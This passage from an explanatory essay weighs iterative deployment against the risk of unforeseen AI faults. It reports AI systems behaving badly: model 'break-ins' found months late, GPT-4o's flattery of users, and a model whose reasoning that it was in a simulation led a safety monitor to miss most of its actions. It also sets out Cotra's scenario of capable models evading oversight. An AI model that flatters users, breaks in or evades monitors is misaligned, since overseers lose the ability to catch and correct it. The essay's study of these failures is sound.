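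The Mythos 5 incident is a less direct example. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When staff removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages and actions, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no sign that training had increasingly rewarded this kind of reasoning, so repeated fine-tuning probably did not create it. But a developer that relied on the monitor to find faults for the next round of fine-tuning would have missed this one.

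Other evidence suggests that training can also reduce faults a developer has not seen. Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning until the incidents, yet its newest models showed less of it, scoring about 1.7 and 1.6 on its ten-point scale, compared with about 4.5 to 5.9 for most older ones. Mythos 5 interrupted the trend with a score of about 4. The repairs that Chen and colleagues tested also reduced faults on benchmarks not used in the search. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that RL on realistic scenarios improved behaviour in subjects outside the training, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. All of these results, however, cover only behaviour that someone thought to test.

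### The case for learning from use

Defenders of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from each one, reply that nobody can foresee every fault. OpenAI takes this position in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It expects AI to advance through a series of increasingly capable systems, and argues that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It also calls for several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster.

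Experience with deployed assistants supports much of this. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but users exposed it within days. Complaints about ChatGPT's tone led staff to discover its references to goblins. Anthropic used its break-ins to create new tests and training tasks. The simulation by Williams and colleagues requires conversations from an earlier release, so without deployment OpenAI would have had far less realistic material for it.

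Wentworth's objection is compatible with all of these successes, because in each case people noticed the fault and had time to correct it, though they did not always notice quickly. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August. Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it no longer took the models' statements about being in a simulation at face value.

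Cotra's scenario is harder to test because it concerns models more capable than any in these experiments. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, which is some evidence that her scenario doesn't describe current Claude models. Anthropic thinks that current training methods can probably correct the specific faults it found, but that making much more powerful models reliably safe is an unsolved problem.

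The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much harm a fault can do before someone finds it. Developers can make many attempts to repair an assistant that gives in to users who are wrong about the length of February. They may not get another attempt if an agent controls important systems and its first serious failure can't be undone.
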